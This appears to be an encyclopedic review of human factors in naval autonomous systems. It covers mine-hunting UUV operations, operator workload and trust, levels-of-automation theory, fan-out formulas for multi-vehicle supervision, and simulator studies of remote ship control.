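# Human factors of autonomous systems in naval and expeditionary operations

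## Naval autonomous systems and the people who operate them

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits interact with their equipment, tasks and organisations. Navies and marine forces now use boats, submersibles, aircraft and ground vehicles that carry nobody and steer themselves for part or all of a mission. *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reported that such boats struck targets and rescued downed aircrew from the water in 2026. People still plan the missions, launch and recover the vehicles, interpret the sensor data, make repairs, and decide whether to use force. Any force that buys these vehicles needs to know how much of this work one person can handle and when that person should trust the machine.

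Most official documents use an older word, "unmanned". The US Navy and Marine Corps' *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (Department of the Navy, 2021) describes the essence of the term as "the physical removal or remote location of the human from the platform". This doesn't specify how much the machine does on its own, so the term covers both a remotely piloted aircraft and a boat that runs a mission by itself within a set area of sea.

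### The vehicles, and where their operators sit

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard, controlled remotely, by its own software, or by both. Small American USVs include the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, which the Navy still uses largely for experiments, and the Saildrone Voyager, a mainly wind-driven craft that can watch a stretch of sea for up to 100 days, according to the U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025). Sea Hunter and Seahawk are medium USVs, about 41 metres long and 142 tonnes fully loaded. The U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) describes them as prototypes that extend what crewed ships can sense, for instance when hunting submarines. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that Sea Hunter, Seahawk and two other USVs covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles on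 one Pacific deployment, mostly under autonomous navigation.

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is often out of contact with its operators for most of a mission. Its best-established naval use is hunting for mines by imaging the seabed with side-scan sonar. Ships also launch drones, such as the MQ-8C Fire Scout helicopter. Marines operate small drones and small ground robots, and have begun to train with the Autonomous Low-Profile Vessel, a half-submerged boat for carrying food, fuel and ammunition to units ashore.

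The operators may work aboard a host ship. On the US Navy's littoral combat ships, the mine-hunting USV's operators sleep in their own berthing container, which takes up space also needed for 11-metre boats, a lift and four or five equipment containers. Naval News' *Update on the U.S. Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Mine Countermeasures Mission Package*, written before the ships first deployed with this equipment in 2025, adds that the USV had to stay within line of sight of the ship.

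Operators can control USVs from shore, but this requires a longer communications link. In April 2025, the US 6th Fleet controlled USVs off Portugal from a temporary operations centre in Naples, according to Holloway's *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* (2025). Britain's Royal Navy uses the Portable Operations Centre, a shipping container that its teams can set up ashore or on a ship (Royal Navy, *Minehunting teams get ready for global operations and crucial training in UK*, 2026).

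On a beach or a quay, the operators are fewer and less specialised. Bobrowski (2025), in *12th LLB Marines Train with ALPV, Enhance Autonomous Logistics Capabilities*, described ten US Marines learning to operate the supply boat at Naha, on Okinawa. They could send it off through a planning interface that works from anywhere in the world, or drive it directly when it was in sight. One of them, a heavy equipment mechanic, had almost never been on a small boat before his first course. The battalion was also preparing Marines to crew rubber boats so that they could unload cargo where there is no port.

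### A mine-hunting mission from start to finish

The US Navy's expeditionary mine countermeasures company has 27 sailors, divided into a command element, a platoon that runs 12 UUVs, a five-person cell that analyses sonar data, and a platoon of explosive ordnance disposal technicians, who deal with the mines themselves. *Expeditionary Mine Countermeasures Company Uses UUVs to Complete Certification Exercise* (Atherton, 2021) describes one company's final test in Florida against simulated mines. *Mine warfare ready and able now*, written by two serving officers and published by the U.S. Naval Institute, describes the equipment.

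For operators, planning mostly means programming each vehicle to run parallel tracks across the area so that its sonar covers all of it. *Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments* (2018) describes this as the typical pattern for finding and classifying mine-like objects. Planners also have to match the vehicle and sonar to the job. The smaller UUV, the Swordfish, has a 900 kHz sonar for searching wide areas quickly and a 1,800 kHz sonar for fine detail.

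Launch is manual work. Sailors can carry a Swordfish, which weighs 83 pounds. The larger Kingfish weighs 600 pounds and usually goes into the water from an 11-metre inflatable boat. Operators who wanted a less visible way to deploy it decided to tow it on a raft behind a small rubber raiding craft. They built the first raft out of Styrofoam and scrap wood from nearby dumpsters, and the Navy later turned it into a properly engineered product.

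The vehicle steers itself during transit and search, for six to eight hours with the Swordfish and more than 20 with the Kingfish, and its operators have little to monitor. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so contact depends on sound, a channel that Costanzi, Fenucci and colleagues (2020), in *Interoperability Among Unmanned Maritime Vehicles*, describe as low in bandwidth, heavily delayed and error-prone. Sonar data is usually processed after the vehicle returns, but some newer software lets the vehicle act on its own data during the mission. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) describes a program that maps the patches of seabed where automatic detection is likely to fall below a threshold set by the operator. The vehicle then goes back over those patches at the end of its run. The paper illustrates the method on a simulated mission.

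Recovery reverses the launch steps, in whatever the weather is by then. The five analysts then review the sonar data and list mine-like contacts. Automatic target cueing software may help them by marking places in the data where a target may be. Marine Technology News reported that the Royal Navy's mine-hunting USV Ariadne carries such software to reduce the amount of data its operators have to review. The Swordfish's higher-resolution sonar can show individual hexagonal bolts on a mine casing. Because the images were this detailed, the commander responsible for mine warfare in the US Fifth Fleet accepted them as identification, although doctrine had required someone to see the mine itself.

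The command element reviews the list and decides what happens next. Disposal technicians then identify each object and make it safe, recover it for study or destroy it, using a diver or a tethered vehicle with a camera. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the system the Royal Navy sent towards the Gulf in 2026 attaches an explosive charge to the mine for the team to fire from a distance. A newer American payload also finds the object again by itself, and an operator then directs the destruction, according to the U.S. Navy's *Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MCM USV)* (2025).

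Mistakes in this chain have very different consequences. An analyst who lists a rock as a possible mine sends a diver or robot to inspect it, but if the analyst leaves out a real mine, nobody later in the chain will look for it, and a ship may set it off unless someone orders a second survey.

### The main terms, with a naval case for each

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and time. Researchers measure it by ratings, performance or physiology. In the mine company, much of the workload comes after the vehicles return. If all six Kingfish ran for 20 hours, they would bring back 120 hours of sonar recordings for five analysts. A company need not run every vehicle at once, and analysts may well review the recordings faster than the vehicles made them, but buying more vehicles can still shift the bottleneck to data analysis. Largely for this reason, Fay, Roberts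 and Stanton argue in *Exploring EID for Future ROV Capabilities* that the handling of UUV data needs more study.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, a Marine steering the supply boat into Naha notices a safety boat on the screen, realises that it is crossing ahead, and works out where both boats will be in a minute. A Marine who only notices the safety boat could still hit it. Traffic makes all three steps harder, and the mechanic in Bobrowski's account found Naha much busier than the San Diego waters where he first trained.

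In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes occasionally while a computer steers continuously. The medium USVs crossed the Pacific largely this way. Researchers who study merchant ships make the same distinction between a remote operator who drives the vessel in real time and one who watches and steps in when needed. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in the transitions between these two roles, during handovers and emergencies. This makes sense because a supervisor who has had nothing to do for hours must suddenly act on information that may be out of date.

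Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Target-cueing software performs worse over a complex seabed than over a plain one, which is why the engineers in the 2024 study mapped the terrain. A well-calibrated analyst relies on the software for images of flat sand but searches images of rock personally. An analyst with the same moderate trust everywhere trusts the software too little over sand and too much over rock.

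Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, such as passing a rocky channel as clear because the software marked nothing there. It is harder to say whether real crews do this. Seapower (2019) quoted a US Navy disposal officer who said UUVs gave his teams "an almost 100% confidence factor" when they call a lane clear. He may have been right about his own vehicles. But the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported the same year that tests of a different mine-hunting UUV, the Knifefish, had produced no data on whether it could tell mines from clutter. The test targets also included mine types that the developers had used to build the system. The evidence would have fallen well short of justifying that level of confidence in the Knifefish.

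Disuse is ignoring automation when one should rely on it, as when a commander sends divers to search a flat, sandy channel that a well-tested UUV has already searched. Costanzi and colleagues, who build uncrewed maritime vehicles, write that a lack of human confidence is slowing their spread. This is disuse only if the vehicles deserve more confidence than they get. A commander who hesitates to rely on a vehicle with little testing behind it may be well calibrated.

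### "Uncrewed" does not mean "without people"

The mine company has 27 people for 12 vehicles. A US Navy oceanography platoon that took part in a British-hosted exercise in 2016 had ten sailors for two to five UUVs, according to the Office of Naval Research. The Royal Navy sent five people to the Baltic with one UUV and one tethered vehicle (Royal Navy, 2024). That comes to between two and five people per vehicle, not counting the crews of the ships that carried them. The ratio is well above zero, though it is crude because the 27 include technicians who never touch a UUV.

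Larger craft come with their own teams. The support ship Lyme Bay left Gibraltar in 2026 with more than 100 specialists for its mine-hunting equipment. The unit that runs Ariadne, a 12-metre USV, combines mine warfare operators with marine and weapons engineers. One petty officer told the Royal Navy (2026) that she was responsible for the boat's hull and had worried about it striking the cradle in the ship's dock. People rode aboard Ariadne during the trials as a safety measure.

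Developers promise that each operator will be able to control more vehicles. One of the engineers behind the Naples demonstration told Holloway that having a single operator command air, surface and underwater vehicles would widen operations "without expanding our personnel requirements". He was describing his own team's product, and Holloway gives no measurement of anyone's workload. The engineer's claim also leaves out the people who charge the batteries, launch the boat and read the sonar. If one operator runs three times as many vehicles, those people have three times as many to look after.

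### What makes this work different from an office or a control tower

Operators of uncrewed systems at sea can lack the steady radio contact, stable floor and end-of-shift relief that an air traffic controller has. Underwater links are slow and intermittent. Surface links are better, but for the littoral combat ship, the sensors strained the available bandwidth and the system lost effectiveness in heavy seas. Operators on the host ship read their screens while the ship rolls. Small teams are more directly exposed to the weather. Seapower's *Navy EOD Group Praises Mk18 UUV Performance in Aleutian Waters* describes a 2019 exercise in the Aleutian Islands that tested UUVs amid cold water, strong currents and 40-knot winds.

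Autonomous systems can also operate for longer than one person can supervise them. A 20-hour survey is longer than any sensible watch, and a craft that stays out for 100 days needs a rota of supervisors, each of whom must learn the current situation from the one before. Few units have people to spare for this. The mine company gives its analysts and vehicle operators the same training so that it can move them between jobs, and the Marines turned a mechanic into a boat operator.

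The 2026 mine clearance of the Strait of Hormuz, during the war between the United States and Iran, shows what searching for mines is like. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that US underwater drones had located more than 100 suspected mines. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, said the International Maritime Organization had put the number of mines in the key shipping lanes at about 80. The two counts come from different bodies at different times, so they cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. But some of the suspected mines were probably other objects, because old anchors, wreckage and rocks also return echoes, and this clutter makes up most of what an analyst looks at.

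Real mines are rare by comparison, but missing one can sink a ship. By early September, maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes in the conflict, and the article mentions only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel. Operators in that position must stay alert through months of searching, even though they almost never find a mine.

Operators of naval autonomous systems also face opponents who want them to doubt those systems, which users of office automation seldom do. A senior Iranian official claimed that only Tehran knew where all the mines were, while analysts found no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims to have laid them. A false claim is easy to make but takes days of surveying to check. An opponent can also re-mine a cleared channel overnight, so even a correct report that it is clear can quickly become outdated.

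The same conditions limit what researchers can find out. They can use theory about dividing tasks between people and machines to predict the direction of an effect, but seldom its size at sea. Simulator experiments can measure workload and error precisely. Some, such as the interface research at SSC Pacific, a US Navy laboratory, have had help from fleet units, but many use students in rooms that don't move, with far more targets per hour than any sailor meets. Surveys, games and interviews record what people say they would trust, which may not match what they do on watch. Sea trials use the real vehicles, though the official reports usually assess the equipment and leave out the operator. Field studies with Marines come close to the real job, but the groups can be as small as ten, with no comparison group. Accident investigations reconstruct single failures in detail and omit the uneventful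 missions on which people did the same things. Combat provides the most realistic evidence, which is also the hardest to inspect. For example, Axios reported that private contractors removed or detonated the mines at Hormuz, while the American commander, quoted by Janes, credited navy divers, SEALs and air power, so it is unclear from the public record who did the work.

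## Theories of task division and operator workload

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks a person does, which a machine does and which they share. The oldest method is to list what each does well. The psychologist Paul Fitts published the best-known list in 1951, which says people are better at noticing faint signals, improvising and using judgement, while machines are better at reacting fast, repeating routine tasks and calculating. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, consider the list still broadly right. However, the list doesn't help much with a job like avoiding a collision, which needs both sets of strengths within a few minutes. A designer has to divide such a job into parts before allocating them.

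### Four stages of avoiding a collision

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For example, an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) crossing a strait may meet a cargo ship approaching from starboard (its right). The international collision regulations require a powered vessel to keep out of the way of another crossing from that side, so the USV has to act.

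| Stage | In this encounter | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detecting the cargo ship | The operator watches raw radar and camera pictures | Software removes clutter and displays only what it classes as vessels |
| Information analysis | Working out how close the two will pass and which must give way | The operator judges this from the ship's track | Software calculates the closest approach and applies the rule |
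| Decision and action selection | Choosing to slow down, or to turn and pass behind the ship | The operator chooses, perhaps from a list | Software chooses, and may allow the operator a short time to object |
| Action implementation | Turning, holding the new course, returning to the track | The operator steers remotely | An autopilot steers |

An error in the first stage affects all the later ones. If the software discards a wooden fishing boat as clutter, the USV may still hit it even if the other three stages work perfectly. The operator, who sees the same filtered picture, has little chance of noticing. An error in the third stage is easier to catch, because an operator who can see all the traffic may realise that the chosen turn leads into the path of a second ship.

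Most official scales are cruder than this. Sheridan and William Verplank published a single ten-level scale in 1978, from fully manual to fully computer-controlled, and Zhang and colleagues note that later scales keep the same principle. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, uses four degrees for ships: automated support for a crew, remote control with seafarers aboard, remote control without them, and full autonomy. The middle two differ only in whether anybody is on the ship, so knowing a USV's degree does little to clarify what its operator has to do. *Maritime autonomous surface ships can we learn from unmanned aerial vehicle incidents* (2022) adds that levels of automation are not necessarily hierarchical and that one ship may use several in a single voyage.

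Even a well-defined level of autonomy can change in practice. In one scale for autonomous ships, a "delegated" vessel reports a planned action and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time. A "monitored" vessel acts first and reports afterward. If the operator of three delegated boats is still busy with the first when the time to object to the second boat's planned turn runs out, the second boat is in effect monitored.

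### Does more automation make failures worse?

The degree of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does without a person. It rises when designers automate a later stage or give the machine more of the work within a stage. The theory predicts that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but that operators lose situation awareness and practice, so they do worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, comparing more automated systems to taller trees, which fall harder.

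The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended its conclusions in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, and three of them had also written the meta-analysis. For each experiment, the meta-analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when participants had to take over manually, across nine. It was −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.24 for self-rated workload, although in two of the 12 experiments that measured self-rated workload, more automation went with clearly higher workload.

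The trade-off looked steepest at the boundary between the second and third stages. Six experiments compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped to select the action, and the figures were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The meta-analysts attribute this to people staying aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves. For the USV, this would mean that software can safely do more of the detecting and calculating, but an operator who may have to take over should keep choosing the turn.

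However, the −0.90 is fragile because, judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. None of the figures measures the size of an effect. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysts recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant. A navy therefore can't use their results to estimate how many more seconds an operator would need to take control. In all but four of the experiments, the participants were students.

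Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that features of the simulation and its measures made it an inadequate test. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms one by one and kept their sceptical conclusion. A null result is hard to interpret without knowing how small an effect the experiment could have detected. A later commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support "no effect".

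Naval operators resemble the nuclear operators more than the students in their training and the complexity of their work, so the trade-off should be treated as a plausible warning for USVs rather than an established law. The ranking method also leaves out a comparison that navies will often face. One USV might have excellent automatic detection but need a person to make every turn, while another has basic detection but turns by itself. The meta-analysts concede that nobody can say which has the higher degree of automation, and none of their 18 experiments involved such a pair.

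### The highly automated warship

Frizell and Weir apply similar reasoning to a future warship that mostly runs itself with a small crew aboard. They adapt the six-level scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, devised for cars. At levels 0 to 2, the operator is in control and the automation helps. At level 3, the automation is in control and the operator monitors it. At level 4, the automation can run by itself in selected conditions, and at level 5 in all conditions. They advise avoiding levels 3 and 4 where possible.

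They argue against level 3 because people are bad at monitoring for long periods, and automation tends to fail suddenly and in the most difficult situations, leaving the operator no time to prepare before stepping in. Level 4 can work for a car, which can plan a handover before it leaves the motorway, or pull over if the driver isn't ready. But a warship may need its operator just after a missile has hit it. Also, if a level 4 system works alone most of the time, its operators lose their skills, but if it often needs help, it hardly reduces the crew's work.

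Adding a second automatic system to rescue the first may not solve this. If the backup also fails, the operator becomes what Frizell and Weir call the third line of defence, and has to step in later, with more damage and even less idea of what has happened. They also show how a designer can create a level 3 job by accident, by automating two posts in a team and leaving one person to watch both machines. This shrinks the crew as intended, but gives that person a job that people do badly. To spot such cases, Frizell and Weir recommend classifying each function separately instead of giving the whole ship a level.

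Their paper argues from principles and from experience with cars, and they ran no experiment on a ship's crew. Their argument is awkward for existing USVs because supervisory control is level 3 or 4. If they are right, navies should either give the supervisor more of the work or trust the boat fully and accept that it will sometimes fail with nobody to intervene.

Navies already accept that a UUV runs without a human backup for most of its dive, because nobody can take over while it is out of contact. If it fails, the usual result is a lost vehicle and an unsearched strip of seabed, which a commander can tolerate. A USV that fails in a shipping lane, however, could kill people on another vessel. Having nobody aboard therefore makes Frizell and Weir's level 5 easier to accept at sea, but only where few other people are nearby.

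### Coactive design

Levels and stages divide work between a person and a machine. Coactive design assumes that the two will depend on each other throughout. The robotics researcher Matthew Johnson developed the method, which drew attention after his work in the 2013 and 2015 robotics contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (Zach, 2016), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps captain, applied it to a planned Marine Corps team of people, drones and ground robots.

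The designer first breaks a task into the smallest abilities that it requires. For each ability, the designer then works out which team member could provide it, which others could help, and what they would need from one another to do so. These needs become the requirements for the system. They fall under three headings:

- **Observability:** each member can perceive the relevant state of the others. The USV's display includes the contacts it is tracking and how sure it is of each. The software also registers whether the operator has seen a warning.
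- **Predictability:** each member's actions are regular enough for the others to plan around. The USV always begins its turn at about the same distance and displays its intended track beforehand.
- **Directability:** one member can influence what another does. The operator can tell the USV to pass behind the cargo ship without having to steer it there.

The main objection to level scales is that they leave out the information exchanged between the operator and the vehicle, which the designer needs to know. Suppose two USVs both turn automatically unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. One displays its planned track and the ship it is avoiding, while the other only sounds a tone. Both are at the same level at every stage, but the operator of the first is much more likely to catch a wrong turn.

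Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more general objection in a reply to David Kaber, another automation researcher. They doubt that experiments on levels of automation can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. They would rather study particular systems in depth and draw design principles from them. On this view, a navy choosing a level of automation for a new boat has to test that boat with the people who will operate it, rather than look up the level in a table.

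Defenders of stages and levels have two good replies. The 2000 framework allows a separate level at each stage, so the complaint that it reduces a system to one number applies better to the older scales. It also makes predictions that experiments can contradict, whereas coactive design lists requirements but does not predict how much better the team will do. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays of an automated process reduced the trade-off, though the meta-analysts thought they had too few experiments to rule out such an effect.

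Zach's thesis used the coactive method to analyse six versions of the team for one step of mission planning: Marines alone, a drone alone, a ground robot alone, and three combinations. If one member fails, the team already has another way to reach the same result. But the analysis grows quickly as designers add vehicles, and Zach did not test whether a team built to the resulting requirements performed better.

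The method also depends on communications. Operators can observe and direct a USV continuously if it has a good radio link. Once a UUV dives, they may be unable to do either for hours, so they rely almost entirely on its being predictable. The common practice of programming parallel search tracks helps cover the seabed and also lets operators estimate where the vehicle should be without hearing from it.

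### How many vehicles one person can handle

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can control effectively at the same time, depends on how long the operator's tasks take. Researchers first worked out a formula for fan-out for ground robots, using two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore performance to that level.

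One vehicle goes through a full cycle in NT + IT minutes and occupies the operator for IT of them. The number of vehicles that fit into the cycle is therefore:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a USV can run unattended for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. While the first boat runs alone, the operator has time to attend to four others and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. The operator can therefore handle five boats (FO = 8/2 + 1 = 5).

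This result assumes perfect timing and an operator who works every minute of the watch. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Five boats would keep the operator busy 100% of the time, four boats 80% and three boats 60%, so three is the most that keeps the figure below 70%.

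Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting for a person. They distinguish three kinds. A vehicle waits during the interaction itself, while the operator thinks and enters commands. It waits in a queue if the operator is busy with another vehicle. And it waits if the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They count the first kind as part of IT and add the other two together as waiting time (WT):

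FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each USV in the example also waits two minutes, FO = 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3. The operator can manage three boats instead of five, though the boats themselves have not changed.

Putting WT in the denominator is debatable. A boat in a queue takes none of the operator's time, so under a strict time budget, waiting would leave each boat in a bad state for longer but would not reduce the number that the operator could eventually serve. Cummings and Mitchell include WT because, they argue, the operator should have spent this time fixing the vehicle. The formula is also somewhat circular, because the length of the queue depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the formula is supposed to give. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit rather than an accurate prediction, which seems right.

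An experiment with 12 participants then measured the waiting times. Nine were serving officers or officer trainees and three were students, and none had operated drones on real missions. Each participant supervised four simulated armed drones through two 30-minute missions, an easier one with seven changes of plan and a harder one with 13. The amount of computer help varied between participants, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

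Including waiting times cut the predicted fan-out by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. Problems the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier missions and 72% in the harder ones. Queues accounted for much less.

One kind of help highlighted busy periods later in the mission and recommended schedule changes to spread out the work. It backfired because participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed drones that needed immediate attention. Each group had only three people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced much of the difference between versions. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so it could show people being overwhelmed but not how their attention changes after several quiet hours on watch.

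The formulas also treat IT as fixed, although people slow down as they tire. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews experiments on mental fatigue. In one, 33 participants repeatedly switched between tasks for two hours. Their reactions became slower and less accurate, and switching impaired their performance more as time went on. Not every experiment found that the effect of switching grew, and people coped better when they had time to prepare for a switch. If fatigue lengthened IT from two minutes to three in the USV example, the original formula would give 3.7, so the operator could handle only three boats even with no waiting.

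*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, argues that existing fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because neglect time (NT) mixes up what a robot can do with how people behave. If an operator leaves a USV alone for 20 minutes, the measured NT is the same whether the USV is reliable or the operator has forgotten about it.

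Engineers who work with highly autonomous drones instead object that the theory is based on ground robots that needed a lot of help. A small team can fly hundreds of drones in a light show, which seems to support the objection, but the formula also allows a huge fan-out in this case because the drones follow a fixed programme through cleared airspace and their neglect time is roughly the length of the show. The same drones would need far more attention if they had to search a harbour. Fan-out depends on the mission as much as on the vehicle, so planners can infer little about one mission from a figure measured on another.

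The formula also assumes identical, independent vehicles, which a naval operator may not have. Queueing models relax this assumption by treating the vehicles as customers with different needs and the operator as the only server. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator runs uncrewed aircraft, USVs and UUVs together while protecting an asset from several enemies at once.

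### Six ships per operator

A well-known staffing figure for uncrewed merchant ships, six ships per operator, comes from MUNIN, a project funded by the European Union that studied uncrewed ocean crossings from 2012 to 2015. *Remote Operation Centres for Autonomous Ships*, which summarises later papers by the MUNIN researcher Thomas Porathe, explains that the operator would spend about ten minutes of each hour "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its progress, the traffic, the weather and its systems. The figure applied to open ocean with little traffic, and an operator would have fewer ships elsewhere.

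In the fan-out formula, interaction time (IT) is ten minutes and neglect time (NT) is 50, so FO = 50/10 + 1 = 6. The plan is at the theoretical maximum of six ships, with no waiting and no spare minutes. Limiting busy time to 70% would allow 42 minutes of visits per hour, enough for four ships.

The plan could still work, because the visits are routine checks that the operator can postpone when something urgent comes up, and a ship in mid-ocean could probably go much longer than 50 minutes without one. But the visits are meant to keep the operator aware of every ship, and they are the first task the operator drops in an emergency. A problem that takes 40 minutes displaces four visits, just when losing track of the other ships would do the most harm.

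An operator whose average workload is low may still respond too late when alarms coincide. Suppose that each of the six ships raises an alarm once every ten hours on average, and that each alarm takes half an hour to deal with. The operator is then busy for an average of only 18 minutes an hour. But if alarms occur independently, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the other five ships will raise an alarm while the operator is handling the first. If the operator finishes the first job before starting the second, the second ship waits about 15 minutes on average. Two ships four nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, would collide in eight minutes, well before the operator could respond to an alarm that had to wait that long.

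In naval use, the alarms would often not be independent. If six USVs share a satellite link, they can all lose it at once. An opponent who knows how many boats each operator has can also jam or approach several together to overload the operator.

MUNIN's researchers tested the idea. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a workstation with six screens. Each ship had nine information panels, each with a flag that turned yellow for a problem worth checking and red for a critical one. The flags are a sensible way to reduce the waiting time that Cummings and Mitchell found most harmful, because operators no longer have to discover every problem themselves. However, the flags work only for problems that the ship's software detects.

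Two sets of simulator sessions in Germany covered single events on one ship. In a third set, at Chalmers University in Sweden, people with navigation experience handled alarms on up to two ships at once while answering radio calls and doing other administrative work. Participants generally coped by setting priorities, but had to concentrate harder. MacKinnon and colleagues called the claim that one operator could manage six ships during two simultaneous events "inconclusive due to limited data analysis". They recorded their other hypotheses about the workstation as "not declined", which is weak support because the tests did not compare six ships with three or nine.

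A separate test of a system for precise remote manoeuvring went badly. The researchers attributed this mainly to the operators having had too little chance to get used to how the ship handled, and to the system's limited functions. Both problems may be fixable, but unfamiliarity would be a bigger problem for an operator who is responsible for six different ships and rarely steers any of them.

Hansa (2021), a shipping magazine, considers boredom a greater risk than overload in a mature system. When an alarm sounds, the bored operator suddenly has to call up a mass of information. Hansa describes a dispute over whether people should have "six seconds or six minutes" to take over. Engineers want the shorter time, so that the operator can solve the technical problem, and human factors specialists argue for longer. The theory gives some support to the specialists, because an operator who has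 been visiting five other ships has to rebuild all three parts of situation awareness before acting.

In commercial practice, each operator still supervises fewer than six vessels. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports on a Norwegian project that received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025, moved to two vessels per operator that October, and reached three in 2026. These steps show what a regulator and an operating company were willing to allow, but they don't measure the operators' workload or how close they were to their limit.

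A control centre also needs more staff than a ratio of six ships per operator suggests. Porathe's plan had about 100 ships, watched from three control rooms with six operators and a supervisor in each. If each of these 21 posts must be filled for all 168 hours of the week and each person works 40, the centre needs about 88 people, before allowing for holidays, sickness, or the captains and engineers who help with difficult cases. This is close to one person per ship, which is still far fewer than a full crew, but a navy that planned for one operator per six USVs without counting the other shifts would be badly short of people.

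### Computer models of whole crews

Fan-out covers one operator, but researchers have also studied whole task forces, using simulations of organisations in which software represents the people, the tasks and the flow of information between them. *Manned-Unmanned Teaming in Distributed Maritime Operations* (Nissen, 2019), a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, models a US naval task force on surveillance missions. The force includes aircraft carriers, destroyers, littoral combat ships, crewed jets and helicopters, and three kinds of uncrewed aircraft: the ScanEagle, Fire Scout and Triton.

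Nissen combined six degrees of autonomy with four levels of interdependence (how much the units rely on one another) to produce 24 versions of the mission. He ran each version 50 times, for 1,200 runs in all, and compared the versions on eight measures, including duration, coordination and risk. The project's summary reports that autonomy, interdependence and the way the force was organised all had "major effects" on performance. It does not give the size of these effects, so a planner could not use it to choose a crew.

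No sailors took part in the simulations. The repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance within the model, but more runs would not show whether real officers respond to autonomous aircraft as the simulated ones do. The software has undergone nearly three decades of validation since its origins at Stanford University, but most of that period came before navies had much experience with highly autonomous vehicles. Nissen recommended testing the most promising arrangements in laboratory experiments with experienced officers and sailors, and then aboard ships and aircraft.

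His inclusion of interdependence still improves on fan-out, which assumes that each vehicle needs attention only from its operator. If a drone finds a suspicious boat and a helicopter has to go and look, the drone's operator must also brief the helicopter crew. A formula built for independent vehicles leaves out the time this takes. Adding a second drone could therefore more than double the operator's work.

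Other modelling suggests that crews should have some slack. In one simulation of several people sharing control of a group of robots, teams with spare capacity could outperform teams working at or near their maximum. This is consistent with the need to handle alarms that coincide, since an operator who looks underemployed for most of the watch can respond to the second alarm.

Navies may be tempted to use that slack by merging jobs. The Royal Netherlands Navy hosted a shipboard case study in which one operator did two jobs, flying a small drone and running its sensors, with a combined display. In the simulated maritime scenario, operations could still be effective with the merged job. The researchers called the study a first step because it did not cover other types of mission or all of an operator's tasks during a flight.

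## Simulator experiments on controlling one vessel or several

The littoral combat ship has a small crew, so the US Navy expected that one sailor aboard might have to run two USVs at once. *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013) describes five years of work at SSC Pacific to find out whether a sailor could do this and to build a better interface. The software and boats date from 2007 to 2012, so the scores do not describe a present-day USV. But most participants were sailors from the units due to operate the boats, which is rare in this field.

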